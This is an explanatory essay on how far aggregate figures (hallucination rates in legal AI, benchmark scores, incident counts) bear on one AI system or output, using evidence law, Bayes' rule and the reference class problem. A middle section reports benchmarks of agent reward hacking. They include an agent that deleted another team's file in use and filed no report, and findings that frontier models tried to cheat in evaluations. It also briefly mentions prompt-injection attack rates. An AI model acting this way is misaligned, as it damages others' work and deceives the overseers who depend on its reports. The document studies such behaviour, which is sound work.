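# Aggregate statistics as evidence about the reliability of a particular AI system

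## What is being asked, and what do the terms mean?

An aggregate statistic is a figure summed or averaged over many cases. Much of what the public knows about artificial intelligence comes from such figures, including chatbot error rates, benchmark scores, running totals of reported failures, and years of service without an accident. But the people who consult them usually want to know about a particular case. A hospital wants to know about the diagnostic system it is buying, and a judge about a document that a program helped to write. Probability theorists and scholars of evidence law have long asked how far a figure for many cases is evidence about a single case. Researchers and courts now face this question with AI systems, for which general figures are plentiful but facts about a particular system, such as its logs, are often hard to get.

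In October 2025 Steven Howe, a court-appointed defence lawyer in Kentucky, filed an appeal brief for John Farris, who was challenging his sentence in a drug case. A member of Howe's staff had uploaded the trial court's documents to CoCounsel, the AI platform of the legal database Westlaw, and Howe had then spent six hours working on the draft it produced. Suppose a reader had objected, before looking anything up, that these systems invent citations.

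The objection would have been a good reason to check the brief, but it would not have shown that any citation was false, or which one. Read literally, it would have been wrong, because the legal authorities were real, according to *United States v. Farris* (2026), the Sixth Circuit's opinion on Howe's conduct. But three passages in quotation marks appeared nowhere in the sources, and the brief said one decision had reversed a sentence increase that the decision had upheld. The judges became suspicious when they saw the file name "CoCounsel Skill Results", and then opened the sources. Their opinion cites a study of error rates in legal AI tools, but to make a different point, that lawyers should expect errors even from tools that trusted companies sell.

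Part of the trouble lies in the word "invent". AI researchers speak of hallucinations, and Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, sort the legal ones into five types: a case that does not exist, a real reference under another case's name, a wrong page, an altered quotation, and a real case cited for something it does not support. When they measure how often chatbots hallucinate, they count only nonexistent cases and mismatched names. A federal magistrate judge in New York drew the line elsewhere. In a ruling that The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (2026) reproduces, the judge did not call a citation "fabricated" if its only fault was a wrong case name. Such a citation raises the chatbots' measured rate and would not have counted against the New York lawyer. Howe's three quotations fall outside both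 definitions. Yet misused authorities are common: of 2,203 court matters in one public tracker, 933 involve a real authority cited for a proposition it does not support, reports Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*

### From AI systems in general to a single output

"These systems invent citations" is a claim about a class, and its target is one line in one brief. Several levels lie between them.

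| Level | In the citation example | What a rate at this level averages over |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems as a class | Language models that answer legal questions | Model families |
| Model family | OpenAI's GPT models | Successive versions |
| Model version | GPT-5.1 | The ways people deploy it |
| Version as deployed | GPT-5.1 with certain instructions, tools and users | Single outputs |
| Single output | One citation in one brief | Nothing: the citation is correct or it is not |

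The statistic for an "individual" at each level is an average over the level below. GPT-5.1 is one individual among OpenAI's models, but its error rate is an average over all its users, purposes and tools.

An average across models can hide large differences between them. *NitiBench+* (2026) compared 33 models on legal question answering in Thai. Without a search tool, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Terra invented 0.2 percent of their checkable citations, while GLM 5.3 Flash invented 14.9 percent. Two small Nemotron models produced most of the 16,209 citations to laws that do not exist, so the pooled total mostly reflects those two models.

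Error rates can vary widely within a model family, so knowing a system's family is limited evidence of its reliability. Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 drafting prompts to eight successive ChatGPT models and found that GPT-3.5 invented about 25 percent of its citations, the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024 invented 1.23 percent, and GPT-5.1 invented 6.57 percent. Extrapolating the improvement in 2024 would have given wrong predictions for the models that followed. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) found that the share of invented academic references fell from 45.3 to 11.4 percent between GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini but rose from 48.8 to 56.8 percent between two generations of Anthropic's Haiku.

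Reliability also depends on how a model is deployed. When *NitiBench+* gave models a search tool, the share of cited sections that were invented fell to zero or nearly zero for all 13 proprietary models. Several smaller models seldom or never used the tool, and one of them still invented 23.8 percent of the sections it cited. A figure for a version is therefore of little use unless the reader knows what tools that version had and whether it used them.

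Lawyers use the term "group-to-individual inference" for the step from a general figure to a particular case. Faigman, Monahan and Slobogin (2014), in *Group to Individual (G2i) Inference in Scientific Expert Testimony*, summarize the difficulty as "scientists generalize while courts particularize". A further difficulty is choosing the reference class, the group to which a system is assigned, because every system belongs to many groups at once.

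### Base rates, benchmark scores and incident counts

A base rate is how often a feature occurs in a group, before anything is known about a particular member. The best-known one for legal AI comes from Varun Magesh and colleagues (2025), whose study the *Farris* opinion cites. They found that commercial legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering hallucinated on 17 to 33 percent of queries. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) quotes that range and gives *Farris* as an example, but the range does not show what happened in Howe's brief, and one bad brief cannot confirm the range. The range is a share of queries, while Liu and colleagues count citations, so their 6.57 percent is not directly comparable with it.

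A benchmark score records how one model version did on a fixed set of tasks. CaseHOLD, a benchmark built from US court opinions, tests whether a model can identify which of five holdings a court attributed to a cited case. Demir found that Gemini 3.8 Flash picked the right one 88.2 percent of the time. Demir then replaced the correct holding with a similar one in 1,670 of the 5,314 items and added the option "none of these". On the altered items the model chose a wrong holding 37.8 percent of the time. The second figure is more relevant to whether a tool will report that it has found no authority, but the published benchmark includes only the test behind the first.

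An incident count adds up known failures. The French lawyer Damien Charlotin maintains a database of legal decisions in which a court found, or implied, that a party had relied on hallucinated material. It held 1,600 examples in June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). This total has no denominator, since nobody counts the error-free briefs that people wrote with AI. Howe's brief appears in a different collection, the AI Incident Database, as *Incident 1572* (2026). The entry lists the implicated systems as CoCounsel, "AI-assisted legal research systems" and "Large language models", so it links one output to a product and two whole classes of system.

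All three kinds of figure measure reliability, meaning how often a system's outputs are correct on a stated task under stated conditions. Lawyers sometimes use the word more narrowly. Grimm, Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence as Evidence*, call accuracy "validity" and keep "reliability" for consistent results in similar circumstances. Truthfulness is whether a system's statements match what its own information supports. A legal assistant that faithfully reproduces an out-of-date database is therefore truthful but unreliable. If it instead guesses without any supporting information, it may happen to name a real case, giving a correct answer without being truthful.

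Demir, drawing on work by Kalai and colleagues, attributes hallucination partly to training and scoring that reward guessing over admitting uncertainty, which would be a cause of untruthfulness. But the 37.8 percent figure does not prove untruthfulness, because some of the wrong picks may be plain misjudgements. The substituted holdings were worded like the missing ones, and the models had to choose a single option while running on their lowest reasoning settings.

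### Relevance, admissibility, weight and sufficiency

Suppose the objection reaches a court, where one side claims that a citation is invented and offers the 17 to 33 percent range as evidence. Arguments over such evidence often go wrong at the start because people call a statistic irrelevant when they mean that it does not prove the point.

The legal standard for relevance is very low. Under Rule 401 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, evidence is relevant if it has "any tendency to make a fact more or less probable" and the fact matters to the case. The drafters' note, which the U.S. Code's *Rules of Evidence* (2011) prints below the rule, defends this standard with the remark "A brick is not a wall", meaning that one piece of evidence need not prove the case by itself. The range meets the standard, since someone who learns that such tools err this often has more reason to doubt the citation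 than someone who thinks they never err. The note also describes relevance as a relation between an item of evidence and a particular matter to be proved. The same range is strong evidence that Howe should have checked the draft but weak evidence that a given quotation is false.

Admissibility is whether the court may consider the evidence at all. Rule 402 admits relevant evidence unless some other law or rule bars it, and Rule 403 lets a judge exclude it when dangers such as unfair prejudice, confusion or wasted time substantially outweigh its value. The drafters add that the judge may consider whether other means of proof are available. There is nearly always another way to prove whether a citation is real, so a judge could sensibly refuse to hear expert testimony on hallucination rates when a clerk can look the case up. Charlotin similarly told the AFP news agency that the only way to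 know that a citation exists is to check it.

Weight is how much the evidence, once admitted, should change the judgement. The range deserves more weight if the disputed tool resembles the ones in the study and less if it is newer or does a different job. Sufficiency is whether the evidence can support a finding alone. In US civil cases the usual standard is the preponderance of the evidence, which on a probabilistic reading means a probability above 0.5 (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Legal Probabilism*, 2021). Even the top of the range is below that, and courts are often reluctant to rest a finding on a bare statistic anyway. Judges mix up these questions too. The federal rule on expert testimony was amended in 2023 partly because many courts had treated its conditions for admission as matters of weight (Furman, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, 2026).

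Probability theory makes the distinctions exact. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability of the rival claim, and Bayes' rule states how evidence should change them:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the rival claim is true.

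Suppose GPT-5.1 supplies a citation and the claim to be assessed is that the case is invented. Liu and colleagues' 6.57 percent rate gives prior odds of 0.0657/0.9343, or about 0.07. The user searches a free database of court opinions and finds nothing. Assume, for illustration, that the database lacks 5 percent of real cases and contains no invented ones. An empty search then has a probability of 1 if the case is invented and 0.05 if it is real, a likelihood ratio of 20. The posterior odds are 0.07 × 20 = 1.4, or a probability of about 58 percent. The same empty search would give a probability of 20 percent for the GPT-4o release with the 1.23 percent rate, and 87 percent for GPT-3.5. All three probabilities may be too high for ordinary drafting, because the study's prompts imitate filings that courts had already flagged for hallucinations.

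On this account, evidence is relevant when its likelihood ratio differs from one, its weight is the size of that ratio, and whether it is sufficient depends on the posterior probability. Admissibility is a legal requirement that the formula doesn't represent. The GPT-4o case shows why it is useful to distinguish weight from sufficiency, because a ratio of 20 is substantial evidence, but the citation is still probably real.

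Some legal scholars reject defining relevant evidence as evidence with a likelihood ratio other than one. Their example is a murder suspect whom a witness saw driving into the victim's town. The prosecution says the suspect came to kill, and the defence says the suspect came to visit family. Both accounts predict the drive equally well, yet every judge would admit the testimony. The usual reply is that the ratio depends on which claims one compares, and the drive helps to settle whether the suspect was in town at all. Likewise, in the citation example, finding the decision in the database refutes the claim that the case is invented, whatever the prior, but does almost nothing to show whether the quotation is accurate.

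Bayes' rule also helps avoid confusing a conditional probability with its reverse. According to The Straits Times, people who filed hallucinated material most often used mainstream chatbots, particularly ChatGPT. This describes how likely someone is to have used ChatGPT if their filing contains hallucinated material. The probability that a filing prepared with ChatGPT contains hallucinated material is a different number, and it could be small if very many people use ChatGPT for legal work.

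### Two kinds of dispute

AI systems come up in disputes in two ways, and statistics play a different role in each. In the first, someone offers an AI output to prove something else. Judge Furman, who chairs the US committee on evidence rules, gives the example of a machine-learning program that compares two works of art. The parties care whether the works are similar, and the program's reliability matters only because the output's value as evidence depends on it.

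The committee has drafted a Rule 707 for AI output that a party presents without an expert. The May 2026 version would require the party to show, among other things, that reliable methods produced the output and were reliably applied to the facts of the case. The party would ordinarily need an expert to show this. *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (Baker Botts, 2026) reports that the committee did not recommend adopting the rule at that stage, and that panelists at an October hearing were still struggling to distinguish "AI-generated" conclusions from ordinary uses of software. The draft's two requirements correspond to Faigman and colleagues' distinction between framework evidence, which supports a general proposition, and diagnostic evidence, which concerns whether the case at hand is an instance of it. A validation study with a low error rate can show that a method is sound, but it can't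 show, for example, that the operator gave an image-comparison program the right two pictures.

In the second kind of dispute, the question is whether the system itself failed. Howe conceded that the AI had produced the three false quotations. If he had not, the court might have had to decide whether they came from CoCounsel or were introduced during his six hours of editing. A general error rate for legal AI tools would have been relevant, as would Howe's 40 years of practice without discipline, but a saved copy of CoCounsel's unedited draft would have settled the question.

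## How does a rate measured on many AI systems bear on one of them?

Suppose 10 percent of the answers from a certain class of AI systems are wrong. If all someone knows about an answer is that it came from a system in that class, it is reasonable to conclude that the answer has a 10 percent probability of being wrong. Logicians call this inference a statistical syllogism. But people who have to judge an AI system nearly always know more about it, such as its developer, version and release date. Each of these facts puts the system in a different class, usually with a different error rate.

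Rates of cheating can differ widely between AI models. The security company Gray Swan tests AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks in several steps using tools. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, contains results from 17 benchmarks. One of them measures reward hacking, which means taking a shortcut instead of doing the job properly. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared build cache. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

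The table gives twelve of the 20 scores. Open-weight models are those whose parameters anyone can download.

| Developer | Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
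| Google | The Gemini 4 model that cheated most | 19.5% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Various | The open-weight model that cheated least | 16.6% |
| Various | The open-weight model that cheated most | 44.1% |

Gemini 4 Neon scored 8.0 percent. A buyer who predicted that score by averaging the other eleven would have got 21.5 percent. Averaging only the other three Google scores would have given 33.6 percent, and averaging only the other two Gemini 4 scores would have given about 19 percent. The closest of these predictions, 6.8 percent, comes from averaging the three models with reports dated within a week before Neon's (GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Hydrogen), a group that few people would have chosen beforehand.

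The English logician John Venn wrote in 1876 that everything has an indefinite number of properties and so belongs to an indefinite number of classes. His example was the probability that John Smith, a consumptive Englishman aged fifty, would live to sixty-one. Death rates for Englishmen of fifty and death rates for consumptives give different answers. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach later called this the problem of the reference class.

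Bayes' rule still depends on the choice of reference class, because the class supplies the prior odds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses blood from a crime scene that matches the defendant and would also match 5 percent of unrelated people, which gives a likelihood ratio of 20. If the blood could have come from any of 100 suspects, the match makes the probability that it is the defendant's about one in six. If it could have come from any of 10,000 townspeople, the same match makes the probability about one in 500.

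### Which class should one use?

Reichenbach's answer was to use the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. By this rule, the buyer should prefer statistics on the Gemini 4 models to statistics on all of Google's models, and those to statistics on all models. The rule works when the classes are nested, as these are. But the Gemini 4 models and the models released in November 2026 overlap without either class containing the other, and the rule gives no way to choose between them.

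Narrowing the class of cases also quickly reduces the available data. For example, probabilistic genotyping programs estimate how strongly a mixed DNA sample points to a particular person. *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software* (Abebe, Hardt and colleagues, 2022) cites work listing more than 20 factors that affect how well these programs perform, including the number of people in the mixture, the amount of DNA and the presence of close relatives. If each of 20 factors could take only two values, there would be 1,048,576 combinations. STRmix, one of the most widely used programs, had worked on about 220,000 cases by its creator's count, so most combinations would have no cases. Abebe and colleagues conclude that defence lawyers should be able to test the software on the kinds of input most relevant to their client's case. Such testing in effect produces data for the narrow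 class, instead of relying on a rate from a wider one.

How narrow the class should be is a question that statisticians face whenever they build a model, and the legal scholar Edward Cheng proposed in 2009 that courts should borrow their solution. Each way of dividing up the cases amounts to a model that predicts every member of a group by the group's average. Finer divisions always fit the existing data at least as well, but each average then rests on fewer cases and picks up more of their accidents. Statisticians therefore use criteria that reward fit and penalize complexity. A common one is Akaike's information criterion:

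AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of quantities to estimate, L is the probability that the fitted model gives to the observed data, and a lower score is better. Splitting a class in two adds one quantity to estimate, so it improves the score only if ln L rises by more than one.

Cheng pointed out that a court only has to compare the reference classes that the parties propose, not find the best possible one. A much-discussed example is Charles Shonubi, whom customs officers caught smuggling heroin at New York's JFK airport in 1991. His sentence depended partly on how much heroin he had carried on seven earlier, undetected trips. The prosecution offered data on the amounts found on other Nigerian smugglers at the same airport over the same period. Critics replied that Shonubi belonged to many other classes, including toll collectors on the George Washington Bridge. On Cheng's approach,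 a court can easily dismiss that class, because nobody thinks that collecting tolls predicts how much heroin a smuggler carries. A defence lawyer who objected to the prosecution's class would have to propose one that predicted the quantities better.

These criteria rate a class by how well it predicts overall, so the best-rated class may still predict poorly for the case in dispute. Grouping the twelve cheating scores by developer predicts GPT-6.2 Sol's score very well, since its 1.1 percent is close to the 0.8 percent of the other OpenAI model. For Gemini 4 Neon, it predicts worse than ignoring the developer, since the other Google scores include Gemini 3.8 Flash's 62.8 percent. The criteria can also compare only recorded features. A class that predicts one trait well may not predict another. Google's newest models had middling cheating scores but were among the most resistant to prompt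 injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives attack success rates of 2.3 and 2.5 percent for two Gemini 4 models and 94.3 percent for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

In a 2007 paper, *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too*, the philosopher Alan Hájek argued that probability is always relative to a condition, so there is no right reference class to find. There is one probability that a model cheats given that Google made it, and another given that it belongs to the Gemini 4 family. Both can be correct, and neither is *the* probability that the model cheats. Hájek also argued that some version of the problem affects every account of probability informative enough to guide decisions, including those that don't define probability as a frequency.

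But a buyer deciding whether to use Gemini 4 Neon needs to know which of these probabilities to act on, and Hájek conceded that this practical problem remains. One response is to decline to give a single number. Levi (1996), in *Fallacy and controversy about base rates*, criticized the psychologist Jonathan Koehler for paying too little attention to the difference between being permitted and being required to adopt a base rate as one's own probability, and to the possibility that a probability judgement is indeterminate. A buyer who accepted this could say that Neon's cheating rate was probably somewhere between 7 and 34 percent, the range of the four class averages. That range reflects the buyer's uncertainty but is too wide to settle much, so the obvious next step is to test Neon.

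### Combining the class rate with tests of the system

Once there are some test results for the system itself, the beta-binomial model, a standard tool of Bayesian statistics, can combine them with the class rate and show how much weight each should get.

The model assumes that every system in the class has its own error rate, and that these rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Two numbers, a and b, fix the curve. Its mean is a/(a + b), and the larger a + b is, the more tightly the rates cluster around the mean. If m is the mean and s the standard deviation, which measures how far the systems typically lie from the mean, then

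a + b = m(1 − m)/s² − 1

If a class has an average error rate of 10 percent, then m(1 − m) = 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If the systems differ little, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, then a + b = 0.09/0.0025 − 1 = 35. Since a is a tenth of this sum, the distribution is Beta(3.5, 31.5). If the systems differ a lot, with a standard deviation of 15 points, then a + b = 0.09/0.0225 − 1 = 3, and the distribution is Beta(0.3, 2.7).

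Now someone runs n tests on one system and finds k errors. Bayes' rule turns Beta(a, b) into Beta(a + k, b + n − k), so the new estimate of the system's error rate is

(a + k)/(a + b + n)

The class therefore works like an earlier batch of a + b tests in which a were errors.

| | Systems differ little: Beta(3.5, 31.5) | Systems differ much: Beta(0.3, 2.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 10% | 10% |
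| After 20 tests with no error | 3.5/55 = 6.4% | 0.3/23 = 1.3% |
| After 200 tests with 4 errors | 7.5/235 = 3.2% | 4.3/203 = 2.1% |

Both columns start from the same class average, but after 20 clean tests the estimate for systems that differ little is about five times the other. Each estimate is a weighted average of the class rate and the system's own rate, with a weight of (a + b)/(a + b + n) on the class rate. After 20 tests, this weight is 64 percent if the systems differ little and 13 percent if they differ a lot. After 200 tests, it is 15 percent and 1.5 percent, so both estimates are near the system's own rate of 2 percent.

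The gap arises because a clean record has a different likely explanation in each class. In the varied class, about half of the systems have error rates below 3 percent, and a few very bad ones pull the average up to 10. Twenty correct answers are expected from the good half. In the uniform class, almost no system has an error rate below 1 percent, so luck is a more plausible explanation. A system that errs 10 percent of the time passes 20 tests in a row about 12 percent of the time.

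A class's error rate is good evidence about one system to the extent that the class is uniform, and it matters less as tests of that system accumulate. If every system in the class had exactly the same error rate, no test of one of them would change the estimate. At the other extreme, if the average error rate is 10 percent, the largest possible standard deviation is 30 points, which occurs when a tenth of the systems are always wrong and the rest are always right. One test of a system would then show which kind it is.

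The models in Gray Swan's reward hacking benchmark are much closer to the varied class. The twelve scores in the table have a mean of about 20 percent and a standard deviation of about 21 points, which makes a + b slightly less than 3. The other eight scores fall within the same range, so including them would probably make a + b somewhat larger, but still small. Under the statistical model's assumptions, a handful of runs with a new AI agent should therefore outweigh the average for all earlier agents. An earlier version of the same AI model is not a safe guide either, since the scores of Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 differ by 10 points.

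Some traits are much more uniform than this. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, all the models tried to cheat in cybersecurity evaluations without being prompted to. The institute, AISI, treats its figures as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some cases. This is strong evidence that an untested frontier model will also try to cheat at some point in a long series of such evaluations, but weak evidence about how often it will. A few runs without cheating would hardly weaken the evidence that it will cheat at some point.

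The calculation treats the tests as independent, but in real data they often aren't. Gray Swan, for example, runs each variant of a scenario five times, and an agent that gives in to a temptation once will probably do so again. Five runs of one scenario therefore carry less information than single runs of five scenarios. Faisal reports an interval of 1.2 to 7.8 percent around Opus 5.5's score of 4.1 percent, so considerable uncertainty remains.

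Analysts can also easily overestimate how much the systems in a class differ. Suppose that every system had a true error rate of exactly 10 percent and that an evaluator gave each one 20 questions. Chance alone would give the measured rates a standard deviation of about 6.7 percentage points. An analyst who mistook that spread for real differences between systems would give the class rate too little weight. Analysts can correct for this by subtracting the variance expected from chance.

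Finally, the tests have to resemble the work that the system will do. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, has its own test of how often models cheat, called CheatBench. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* gives Opus 5.5's rate there as 11 percent, which is outside the interval around its score on Gray Swan's test. The two tests tempt the model to cheat in different ways, and Mantas Mazeika, one of CheatBench's authors, said that instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes reduce the cheating. More runs of either test would make its rate more precise but wouldn't explain the difference between them. The formula also doesn't apply directly to a tally of reported failures, because people don't report a random sample of cases.

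### A known rate is still a base rate for the next output

Suppose everyone agrees, after very many tests, that a legal assistant gets 2 percent of its answers wrong. That rate is an average over its answers, so applying it to one disputed answer raises the same reference class problem as applying a rate for many systems to one system.

Suppose 90 percent of the questions put to the assistant are routine and it gets 0.5 percent of them wrong. The other 10 percent concern obscure points, and it gets 15.5 percent of those wrong. The overall error rate is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 15.5 = 2 percent, as before. Someone who knows that the disputed answer concerned an obscure point should put the probability of an error at 15.5 percent, and someone who knows that the question was routine should put it at 0.5 percent. The 2 percent figure is accurate, but it is the right probability only for someone who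 can't tell which kind of question it was. One could keep dividing the questions by jurisdiction, length or the age of the cases involved until no class had enough questions to estimate a rate.

A buyer can run another 200 tests on a system but can't collect more results for a single past answer, because asking the assistant the same question again produces new answers. If the new answers vary, they show how often the assistant errs on that question, which is a rate for a very narrow class. To find out whether the answer it gave last month was correct, somebody has to check that answer.

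A rate is much better evidence about totals than about single cases. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's warning that agents meet chances to cheat many times a day, so a small rate still adds up. An agent that cheats on 0.8 percent of these chances and meets 100 a day will cheat 0.8 times a day on average. If the chances are independent, the probability that it cheats at least once in a day is 1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 55 percent. An employer can use these numbers to plan, for example by deciding how many runs to audit, without knowing which runs were dishonest.

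Whether the disputed answer has a probability of its own, apart from any class, depends on what probability means. *On Individual Risk* (2017), by the statistician A. P. Dawid, compares several views. For those who define probability as a frequency in a long series of similar cases, a single answer has no probability because it is either right or wrong. Others believe a single case can have its own chance, as a radioactive atom has a chance of decaying within the next hour. Still others define probability as a degree of belief that depends on a person's evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most scholars who apply probability to trials hold this last view, partly because trials concern past events that either did or did not happen.

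Dawid distinguished two ways of connecting individuals with groups. The first applies a group's rate to one of its members, which raises the reference class problem. The second starts with a probability for each individual case and uses groups to check those probabilities. If a forecaster gives many answers a 30 percent probability of being wrong, about 30 percent of them should turn out to be wrong. Statisticians call forecasts that pass this check calibrated.

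Calibration alone doesn't identify one correct probability for each case. Suppose two forecasters judge the legal assistant's answers. One gives every answer a 2 percent probability of being wrong, and the other gives 0.5 percent to the routine answers and 15.5 percent to the obscure ones. Both are calibrated, yet they disagree about every answer. Checking calibration on the obscure questions alone distinguishes them, because about 15.5 percent of those answers are wrong and the first forecaster predicted 2 percent.

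In a 1985 paper, Dawid proved that two computable forecasting methods must agree in the long run if each is calibrated on every series of cases that a computer program could select in advance from the available information. In a sense, then, a body of information determines a probability for each individual case. But the result concerns an infinite sequence, so no finite record can establish that probability, and a forecaster with more information could arrive at a different one. Dawid concluded in the 2017 paper that the concept of individual risk remains "subtle and elusive".

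In practice, it is useful to ask what information an individual probability takes into account. The two probabilities given earlier for GPT-5.1's citation, before and after the database search found nothing, were each right for what the user knew at the time.

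## What does a benchmark score show about the system that was tested?

A benchmark score comes from testing the system itself, so nobody has to choose a class of similar systems to take a rate from. But the score is still an average over questions, and people who consult it usually care about a question that isn't on the benchmark.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes two things that a score might estimate. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the benchmark's own questions, and generalized accuracy is its performance on all similar questions. Suppose a model always answers the same way and gets 160 of 200 questions right. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80 percent. Its generalized accuracy is probably close to that,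 but another 200 questions of the same kind would have given a somewhat different figure. The standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/200), or 2.8 percentage points, so a 95 percent confidence interval for generalized accuracy runs from 74.5 to 85.5 percent. Keller and colleagues analysed 22 models on three benchmarks, and NIST's overview of the work, *New Report* (2026), notes that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

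Equal averages can also come from different patterns of success. A set of models averaged about 83 percent on each of two tasks, one about small data tables and the other about whether arguments are logically valid. According to NIST, the models' results varied less between attempts at the same question on the table task than on the logic task, but more from one question to another. So a model that fails a table question will probably fail it again, while failing a logic question is weaker evidence of this.

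### Rewording the questions

People seldom type a question exactly as a benchmark words it. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), Faghih, Cheng and colleagues tested 13 models on four benchmarks of factual knowledge and mathematics. They had GPT-4.1-mini reword each question in several ways and kept only the rewordings that passed automatic checks for identical meaning. Human reviewers judged about 1,250 question pairs and agreed with the checks 92 to 98 percent of the time. The researchers also turned off random sampling so that changes in the answers would come from the wording.

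Rewording the questions changed individual answers far more than overall accuracy. A model's average accuracy across all the wordings was usually within 5 percentage points of its accuracy on the original ones, and never more than 7.3 points away. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the small model Qwen-3 1.7B got 16.9 percent right in the original wording. Taking its most common result across the wordings of each question also gave 16.9 percent, but the two sets of results differed on 23.1 percent of the questions. The totals matched because the model gained about as many correct answers as it lost.

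Larger models were more consistent, but not completely. GPT-4.1 scored 94.0 percent on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Its result on the original wording matched its most common result across wordings on 96.9 percent of the problems, but on 15 percent of them its result was not the same for every wording.

In October the same group published a way to measure this in *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). They define the accessibility of a question, A, as the probability that a model answers it correctly when it is reworded without changing its meaning. They estimated A for 18 to 21 models on each of six benchmarks, typically with seven to ten wordings per question.

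Two models with the same average accessibility can suit different jobs. Suppose model 1 answers every question correctly in 80 percent of the question's wordings, while model 2 answers 80 percent of the questions correctly in every wording and the rest in none. If a user tries k different wordings of a question, the probability that at least one succeeds is the average of 1 − (1 − A)ᵏ over the questions, where A is a question's accessibility, and the probability that all succeed is the average of Aᵏ.

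| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt succeeds | 80% | 80% |
| At least one of five succeeds | 99.97% | 80% |
| All five succeed | 33% | 80% |

A company whose software can detect wrong answers and retry should prefer model 1, while one that passes answers on unchecked should prefer model 2. Faghih and colleagues show this difference with reliability curves, which plot the share of questions whose accessibility is at or above each threshold. Model 1's curve starts above model 2's and ends below it.

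Real models show the same pattern to a lesser degree. On a benchmark of calls to software tools, GPT-5.4 Mini and Qwen-3 1.7B had nearly equal average accessibility, but GPT-5.4 Mini was 9.6 points more likely to succeed on all of five attempts and 6.8 points less likely to succeed on at least one. The largest difference was between Meta's Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects. Their averages were within 0.1 points of each other, but Llama 3 8B was 10.0 points ahead when all five attempts had to succeed and 9.3 points behind when only one had to.

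Among 118 pairs of models with nearly equal averages, the two measures ranked the models in opposite orders 53 percent of the time. Many of these reversals are a result of arithmetic. With two attempts, the two probabilities always add up to twice the average, so if two models have equal averages, the one that leads on one measure must trail by the same amount on the other. The size of the gaps therefore matters more than how often the order reverses, and both gaps exceeded 2 points in only 11 of the 118 pairs.

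A benchmark sometimes records a success on a question although the model fails on most rewordings of it, or a failure although the model succeeds on most of them. For the median model, this happened on 11.3 percent of MMLU questions and 15.3 percent of TruthfulQA questions, and the share was as high as 23.6 percent for one model. Someone who looks up how a model did on the benchmark question closest to their own may therefore get the wrong impression of how it usually does even on that benchmark question.

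Chance might have produced some of these changes, since chatbots normally sample their answers at random. Faghih and colleagues checked this in their October study by giving four models seven wordings of each question and sampling five answers to each wording. Two answers from Qwen-3 8B to the same TruthfulQA question differed in correctness 6.6 percent of the time when the wording was the same and 17.2 percent when it was different. Answers to different wordings disagreed more often than answers to the same wording in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The exception was a model that got about 1 percent of the questions right, which left little room for disagreement.

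Both studies tested small open models and OpenAI models that newer ones have since surpassed, so the percentages may well be lower for the best current systems. In the July study, larger models were more consistent, which is some evidence for this.

### Prompts, scoring and subject matter

A score also depends on choices the evaluators make. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, gave small open models five versions of the instructions for each of five benchmarks. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the five models they studied most closely averaged between 70.5 and 89.7 percent under four of the versions. The remaining version asked the models to reason step by step before giving a letter, and their accuracy apparently fell to between 9.8 and 19.8 percent, which is worse than guessing among four options.

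Accuracy fell because the scoring program read the first character of each response, which is an L when the response begins "Let's consider". The models had not become worse at science. Searching the same responses for the final answer instead recovered 93.8 percent of the lost accuracy on average, and making each model add a single letter after its reasoning recovered all of it.

Other differences were real. On SST-2, which asks whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative, Phi-4-mini's best and worst accuracy across four sets of instructions differed by 8 points, while those of the larger Mistral-7B differed by 50. Model size did not reliably predict this gap on any of the five benchmarks. A buyer who saw only one score per model could not have told which models were sensitive to instructions.

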